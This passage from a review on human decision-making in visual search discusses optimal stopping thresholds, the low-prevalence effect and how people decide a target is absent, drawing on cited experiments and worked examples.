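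Practice may account for part of the disagreement. Hawkins and colleagues found that constant thresholds fitted most people better, while falling thresholds fitted most of the monkeys better in one of the two main analyses. The monkeys had practised far more. An older experiment with extensively trained people also favoured falling thresholds, but a repeat without the long training favoured constant ones. Bornstein and Shvartsman suggest that learning good thresholds takes a lot of feedback. This would fit the results of Kira and colleagues, whose participants had trained for many sessions.

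The task also matters, because falling thresholds are optimal when a deadline is approaching or the difficulty is unknown. Bornstein and Shvartsman recommend looking for them in such tasks. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) cites two studies with response deadlines. In one, people answered with less confidence as the deadline approached, and in the other, falling thresholds described people's judgments of moving dots well. Recordings from monkeys suggest how the brain might lower its thresholds. According to *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* (2018), the activity of some neurons rises during a decision whatever the evidence is, and it rises more steeply under pressure to be fast. If the brain adds this "urgency signal" to the evidence for both answers, it needs less evidence to reach a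 fixed level of activity.

The pigeon lets researchers observe the threshold directly instead of choosing between models. When the evidence had the same known quality on every trial, people stopped at an almost constant distance, which fell only slightly on longer trials. This is close to what Wald's test requires under those conditions.

### Too cautious for the reward rate

Even people who adjust in the right direction may be more careful than they should be to maximize their reward rate. The first pigeon block is a clear case because errors had no penalty. Someone who pressed a key at random after the first step of every trial would have earned about 150 coins from 600 steps. Someone who waited until the pigeon was a fifth of the way to the edge would have earned at most about 110.

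The best threshold therefore rose from almost zero in the first block to about 0.4 in the second, while the median participant raised the threshold by only 0.08. A participant who changed this little must have been too cautious in the first block, too hasty in the second, or both. Most were probably too cautious in the first. If their thresholds had been near zero there, they would have been near 0.08 in the second block. At that threshold, they would have been right only about two-thirds of the time, and they needed 80% to break even. Only two participants had reward rates far from everyone else's in that block.

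Swets and Birdsall's students made the opposite mistake and answered too early when the cost of an error was very high. The two results together resemble the conservatism found with fixed looks, since people's thresholds seem to vary less than the costs do.

People may be cautious partly because they dislike being wrong, apart from any effect on their points. In the earlier example, the drift rate is 4 per second, delays take 2 seconds per trial and each right answer earns one point. The best threshold on the log odds is then 1.95, which gives errors on 12% of trials. A person who feels each error as the loss of an additional point should raise the threshold to about 2.9, which cuts errors to 5% of trials and lowers the reward rate in actual points by just 3%. Like mental effort, a dislike of errors has to be measured separately before it can explain much. The instructions may encourage this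 dislike. Kalburge and colleagues asked people to be as fast and as accurate as possible, although accuracy was worth little in the first block.

The reward rate also changes slowly near its maximum, and it falls less on the cautious side. In the same example, a threshold that is too high by 1 reduces the reward rate by about 4%, while one that is too low by 1 reduces it by about 7%. Someone who is unsure where the best threshold lies should therefore aim a little too high. Kalburge and colleagues describe their participants as content with a good enough reward rate, and the payment may have contributed to this. Their methods section describes a bonus of one dollar for each block in which a person earned at least 80% of the coins of an ideal observer. If so, nobody had a financial reason to do better than 80%. (Elsewhere in the paper, the bonus is proportional to the number of coins.)

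Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. The best threshold depends on the length of the pauses between trials, and a person who overestimates the pauses will wait too long for evidence. Even someone whose estimates are right on average has reason to set the threshold a little high, because setting it too low is worse than setting it too high by the same amount. But Frazier and Yu showed that people who cannot time a deadline well should answer earlier, so a poor sense of time can justify either more caution or less, depending on the task.

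## Deciding that the target is absent

An observer can end a search as soon as they find the target, but if there is none, they have to decide that it would have shown up by now. The optimal observer needs no special rule for this, because every moment without target-like evidence lowers the log odds that a target is present. They fall faster when a target would have been easier to see. With one location and a drift rate of 4 per second, one second of viewing a target-free display lowers the log odds by 4 on average. Starting from even odds, a drop of that size leaves a 2% chance that a target is present. With a drift rate of 0.5, the chance would still be 38%.

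### Why "absent" takes longer

With several locations, let m_l be the drift rate at location l, and let w_l be the current probability that a target, if there is one, is at that location. On a target-free display with continuous evidence, the log odds of presence then fall at an average rate of

m_1 w_1² + m_2 w_2² + … + m_M w_M²

per second. If all the drift rates are 4, this is 4 per second for one location, but only 1 for four equally plausible locations and 0.33 for twelve.

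On a target display, the log odds at first rise just as slowly. But the target's location soon stands out, its w_l approaches 1, and the log odds then rise almost as fast as for a single bar. On a target-free display, a location can lead only by chance, so one takes longer to dominate. Answering "absent" therefore takes longer, and the difference grows with the number of bars. By a rough calculation for thresholds of ±2.69, going from 3 to 12 bars adds about a quarter of a second to the mean time on target displays and about half a second on target-free ones. This ratio of about two to one increases if the observer demands more certainty.

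People's search times often show a similar ratio. In one condition of *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*, each additional item added 76 milliseconds to the time people took to answer "present" and 168 milliseconds to the time they took to answer "absent".

The traditional explanation is that people check the items one by one. On average they find a target halfway through, but they must check every item before answering "absent", which gives a ratio of about two to one. The optimal observer views all the bars at once and gives a similar ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't show which account is right. The way time increases with the number of items is more informative. For the optimal observer, going from 3 to 6 bars adds about as much time as going from 6 to 12. In difficult searches, people's times increase roughly in a straight line, which fits item-by-item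 checking better.

People do not check every item before giving up. According to Wolfe, Hong and colleagues (2025) in *Mixing it up*, experiments have ruled this out even for searches in which people probably do examine items one at a time. Giving up early can also flatten the slope of response time against set size, so a shallow slope does not always mean that search is efficient. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes a study by Dukewich and Klein in which response times rose less steeply with set size when people judged whether a target was present than when they had to locate or identify it, probably because they gave up sooner on large displays and missed more targets.

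### A learned quitting time

Many models of search include a quitting threshold that people adjust from trial to trial. In Chun and Wolfe's 1996 version, each correct "absent" answer makes the next search a little shorter, and each miss makes it longer. If a miss adds 20 times as much time as a correct "absent" answer removes, the quitting time settles where there is one miss for every 20 correct "absent" answers. The miss rate therefore rises when targets are rare, even though the searcher never estimates how rare they are. With no false alarms, it is 5% if half the displays contain a target and 45% if one in ten does.

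This rule requires feedback about misses, which is often unavailable outside the laboratory. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, suggest that people can instead use how long they take to find targets. They tracked people's eyes and secretly inserted a target near the point of gaze at a chosen moment, to vary when people found it without otherwise changing the display. People's quitting times depended on the average discovery time but not on how much discovery times varied.

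A quitting time based on successful searches can be too short for difficult targets. *How did I miss that* reports an experiment in which the target could be one of four specific objects, which people found quickly, or any member of one of four categories, which took longer. When the two kinds were mixed, people missed a relatively high proportion of the category targets. An optimal observer might also miss more of these targets to some extent. After a search long enough to have found an easy target, only a hard one can remain, and further looking produces less evidence per second.

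However, adjustment from trial to trial cannot be the whole explanation. When Wolfe and colleagues mixed four search tasks, people neither looked too long in the easy tasks nor missed too many targets in the hard ones, as they would have if they had used a single quitting time for all four.

People search for a sensible length of time before giving up, even when they have no experience of the task. In the first of two experiments in *Efficient search termination without task experience*, Mazor and Fleming asked 1,187 people to look for a red dot. The other items were either all blue dots, which make a red dot easy to spot, or a mixture of blue dots and red squares, which make it harder. People had practised only with letters, and the first four displays never contained the red dot. In these displays, each additional item added about 18 milliseconds to the time people took to answer "absent"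 when the items were mixed, but almost nothing when they were all blue. This difference was present on the first trial.

### When looking is not worth the time

The prior also affects how long the observer should look. In the one-location example with a drift rate of 4 per second and a penalty of 5 seconds for either error, the optimal thresholds are ±2.69. If only 2% of displays contain a target, the log odds start at ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89, which is already below the lower threshold. The optimal observer therefore answers "absent" without looking and misses every target. The expected loss is only 0.1 seconds per trial, and even a brief look would increase it.

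This changes if misses are more costly. With the penalty for a false alarm still at 5 seconds, looking becomes worthwhile once a miss costs more than about 14 seconds:

| Cost of a miss | Misses if 50% of displays hold a target | Misses if 2% do | Mean look at a target-free display if 2% of displays hold a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6.4% | 100% | 0 s |
| 20 s | 1.3% | 67% | 0.10 s |
| 100 s | 0.2% | 12% | 0.52 s |
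| 250 s | 0.1% | 5% | 0.75 s |

With any of these penalties for a miss, the optimal observer misses a much larger share of the targets when they are rare, so a rise in the miss rate does not by itself show that an observer is irrational. A miss rate of 67% is right if the penalty is 20 seconds, but far too high if it is 250 seconds.

In some real searches, it is easier to judge how bad a miss is compared with lost time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 115 per 100,000. At that prevalence, an observer with the drift rate in this example should skip the look only if a miss is less bad than losing about 220 seconds. The figure for real mammograms would be different, but missing a cancer is much worse than losing four minutes. If radiologists miss more tumours because tumours are rare, the low prevalence alone does not justify the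 extra misses.

### What people do when targets are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and Van Wert demonstrated it in 2010 by gradually lowering the prevalence from 100% to 0% over 500 trials. As targets became rarer, people missed more of them, made fewer false alarms and answered "absent" sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert explained this with two thresholds that change with prevalence. One determines how target-like an item must be before the searcher accepts it, and the other determines when the searcher gives up.

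*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of 1–30% with one of 40–60%. When targets were rare, people's cut-offs shifted towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity (d′) did not reliably change. The average shift is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

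An optimal observer who looks for less time gathers less evidence, so d′ should fall somewhat. With one location and thresholds of ±2.69, lowering the prevalence from 50% to 10% reduces d′ from about 3.0 to 2.5 and moves the cut-off by 1.5 on the same scale. The average results are compatible with either a small drop like this or no drop.

The size of the increase in misses is harder to reconcile with the optimum. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, lowering the prevalence from 50% to 1% made misses four times as common. For an optimal observer with constant costs and few misses at 50%, lowering the prevalence to 2% would already make misses about 50 times as common. People may be adjusting too little, as they do when the viewing time is fixed. But some misses are probably lapses or slips that would happen at any prevalence, which would also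 make the relative increase smaller.

The optimal observer also knows the prior, which people have to learn. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, a conference presentation by Cox (2026), directly compared people who got feedback with people who didn't. They looked for a T among Ls in blocks where 80% or 20% of displays contained one. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets and answered "absent" faster in the 20% blocks. The other 98 showed neither effect reliably and made more false alarms instead. Cox suggests that people who rarely see a target and get no feedback may suspect that they are missing some. Laboratory experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate how much prevalence matters in jobs where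 feedback is rare.

In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people searched for several targets that differed in how often they appeared. They missed more of the rare targets and found them more slowly, but rewards reduced this effect of prevalence. The theory predicts a change in this direction if a reward for finding a target makes a miss more costly.

### Leaving no stone unturned

In many everyday searches, people have to move things to see what is behind them. Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) tested in *No stone unturned* whether people still search thoroughly in such cases when targets are rare. Participants rotated cubes on a screen to look for a T on one of the faces. All the other faces had an L. The first experiment used four cubes and the second used eight. A T was present on 10% of trials for one group and 50% for another.

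As usual, people missed a larger share of the rare targets, but they did not search less. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured equal response times by about 5 to 1 in the first experiment and 7 to 1 in the second. They also favoured the hypothesis that people turned an equal share of the hidden faces into view, by 10 to 1 and 14 to 1. The additional misses therefore came mainly from Ts that people had in view but failed to notice or accept, which corresponds to the first of Wolfe and Van Wert's thresholds.

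Dewis and colleagues had expected people to search less thoroughly, partly because exhaustive checking for rare targets seems wasteful. However, if people always recognize a T when they see it and every face takes equally long to check, the best strategy is either to check every face or to answer "absent" at once. Each face without a T makes it slightly more likely that the next face has one. With four cubes and a prevalence of 10%, this probability rises from 0.42% for the first of the 24 faces to 0.46% for the last, so if the first face is worth checking, all the others are too.

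Whether to start searching depends on how much time avoiding a miss is worth. In a pilot study, checking all four cubes took about 20 seconds. If people stop when they find the T, a complete search takes 19 seconds on average at a prevalence of 10%, and prevents a miss on one trial in ten. Searching is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding a miss is worth more than 190 seconds. At a prevalence of 50%, the threshold is 30 seconds. Although the experiment imposed no such penalty for misses, people in the low-prevalence group behaved as if avoiding one was worth more than three minutes, or as if they regarded a full search as part of the job.

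Dewis and colleagues attribute the difference from ordinary visual search to the hidden surfaces. The difference in search times may have a simpler explanation. The experimenters gave no feedback after the practice trials, and Cox found no reliable change in "absent" times without feedback, even in an ordinary search. An experiment with cubes and feedback could separate the two explanations.

### Stopping too late and too early

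Searching for longer is more useful when it would reveal targets that a glance would miss. Hunt, Nowakowska and colleagues tested whether people take this into account (abstract in Lovell and Sharman, *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2023 Meeting*, 2024). People looked for a line tilted 45° to the right in a grid of 22 by 16 lines. The task was harder when the other lines varied more in orientation. In some blocks the display stayed on until people answered, and in others it disappeared after 200 milliseconds. The drop in accuracy with the short display measures how much people gain from a longer look, so it should predict how much longer they search before giving up when they have unlimited time. Hunt and colleagues found no such relationship. They concluded that people generally search for longer than they need to, and that much of the variation in search times is unrelated to how easy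 the target is to see.

The optimal looking time does not always increase with difficulty, so the missing relationship is less damaging than it seems. In the one-location example, the optimal time is almost the same at drift rates of 1 and 4 per second. Whether people searched for too long also depends on how much they minded missing a target, which the abstract does not report.

Radiologists worry about the opposite problem, called "satisfaction of search", in which finding one abnormality makes them more likely to overlook a second. The name comes from the idea that they stop searching too soon after the first discovery, but earlier tests of this explanation gave mixed results. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists missed more abnormalities when the researchers had added an obvious one, yet they spent just as long on each image.

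Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested the idea with forest scenes containing up to two semi-transparent faces. Each face was either easy to see or blended into its surroundings. Sixty people without medical training and a smaller group of radiologists clicked on each face they found and decided when to move on, but had to average no more than 30 seconds per scene. Both groups found fewer of the well-hidden faces when the scene also contained an obvious one, and they stopped searching earlier after finding the obvious face. Those who stopped earliest missed the most second faces.

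Some of this may have been rational. Each person saw 60 scenes. A hidden face appeared in 12 of the 36 scenes with an obvious face and in 12 of the 24 without one, so the chance of a hidden face was a third when there was an obvious face and a half when there wasn't. An optimal observer who had learned these frequencies would also search less after finding an obvious face and miss more of the hidden ones. Hollingworth and colleagues show that early stopping causes a substantial part of the problem, but not that people stop earlier than they should.

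If a display can contain many targets, foraging theory offers a rule for when to move on, called the marginal value theorem. An animal picking berries, for example, should leave a bush when its current rate of finding them drops to its average rate over the whole trip, including travel. The rule gives time the same value as maximizing the reward rate does. Hong and Wolfe (2024), in *Research on re-searching*, point out that the rule is hard to apply when the searcher finds nothing for long periods, because the current rate is then zero. One solution is to use the expected rate instead, but to estimate it the searcher must know how likely another second of looking is to reveal a target that is still there.

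### Knowing what one would have seen

In *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, Mazor (2025) argues that judging absence always requires this kind of knowledge. People can conclude that a target is absent only by assuming that they would have noticed it. In Mazor's example, a shopper smells no durian, a very strong-smelling fruit, and infers that the shop has none. The shopper then smells a mandarin and becomes more certain. Smelling the mandarin confirms that the shopper's sense of smell is working, though it provides no information about the shop's stock of durian.

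The formula for the likelihood ratio also assumes that the observer knows d′, because the weight of a reading depends on it. If the reading x from a single bar is 0, the log likelihood ratio is −d′²/2. When d′ is 1.5, this reading cuts the odds that the target is present to about a third of their previous value. When d′ is 0.5, it lowers them by only 12%.

This knowledge matters more for "absent" than for "present" when visibility varies. If one target in five leaves no trace in the observer's evidence, the likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.2, however long the observer looks. With even priors, the probability that a target is present then never drops below about 17%. Evidence for presence has no such limit. Mazor reports a matching asymmetry in people, who are slower and less confident when they say "absent", even when they are right. The difference in confidence shrinks or reverses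 when people miss targets because their attention is elsewhere. Mazor's explanation is that people can sense a lapse of attention, and so can tell when they might have missed something, but cannot sense when the image was too poor.

The ideal observer in Chen and Perona's search model knows the drift rate at every location. The following table shows what happens to an observer who doesn't. There is one location, the priors are even, and the true drift rate is 4 per second. The observer answers when the log odds it calculates reach ±2.69.

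| | Observer thinks d′ is half its true value | Observer knows d′ | Observer thinks d′ is twice its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 0.03% | 6.4% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Mean time with a target | 0.90 s | 0.59 s | 0.23 s |
| Mean time without a target | 2.35 s | 0.59 s | 0.15 s |

The observer who overestimates d′ misses half the targets while believing each "absent" answer is 94% likely to be right. Target-free displays look exactly as this observer expects, so only feedback about misses would reveal the mistake. The observer who underestimates d′ rarely misses a target but takes four times as long as necessary when there is none.

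People seem to make the second mistake in at least one kind of search. A mirror-reversed N among normal Ns attracts attention at once, so people find it quickly however many letters there are. But when it is absent, they take longer to answer the more letters there are, as if they were checking them one by one. Mazor attributes this to a gap in people's model of themselves, namely that they do not know an unfamiliar letter would stand out.

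For other searches, such as for a red dot, people's expectations are accurate from the first trial. An alternative explanation is that people just see that everything is blue. Mazor and Fleming reply that this impression is not enough, because people must also know that a single red dot would have changed it. This knowledge need not be conscious, since people can act on it without being able to report it. It might have come from a lifetime of searching, as Wolfe and colleagues suggest, which would make it hard to distinguish a model of one's own perception from a large store of learned quitting times.

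Mazor proposes using how long people take to say "absent" to find out what they believe about their own perception. But those times also depend on how much people mind missing a target. Even an observer who knows d′ exactly should search target-free displays for longer when the penalty for a miss is higher. Someone who is slow to say "absent" may therefore be underestimating their own eyesight or may be anxious not to miss anything. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to set the penalties for errors and time.
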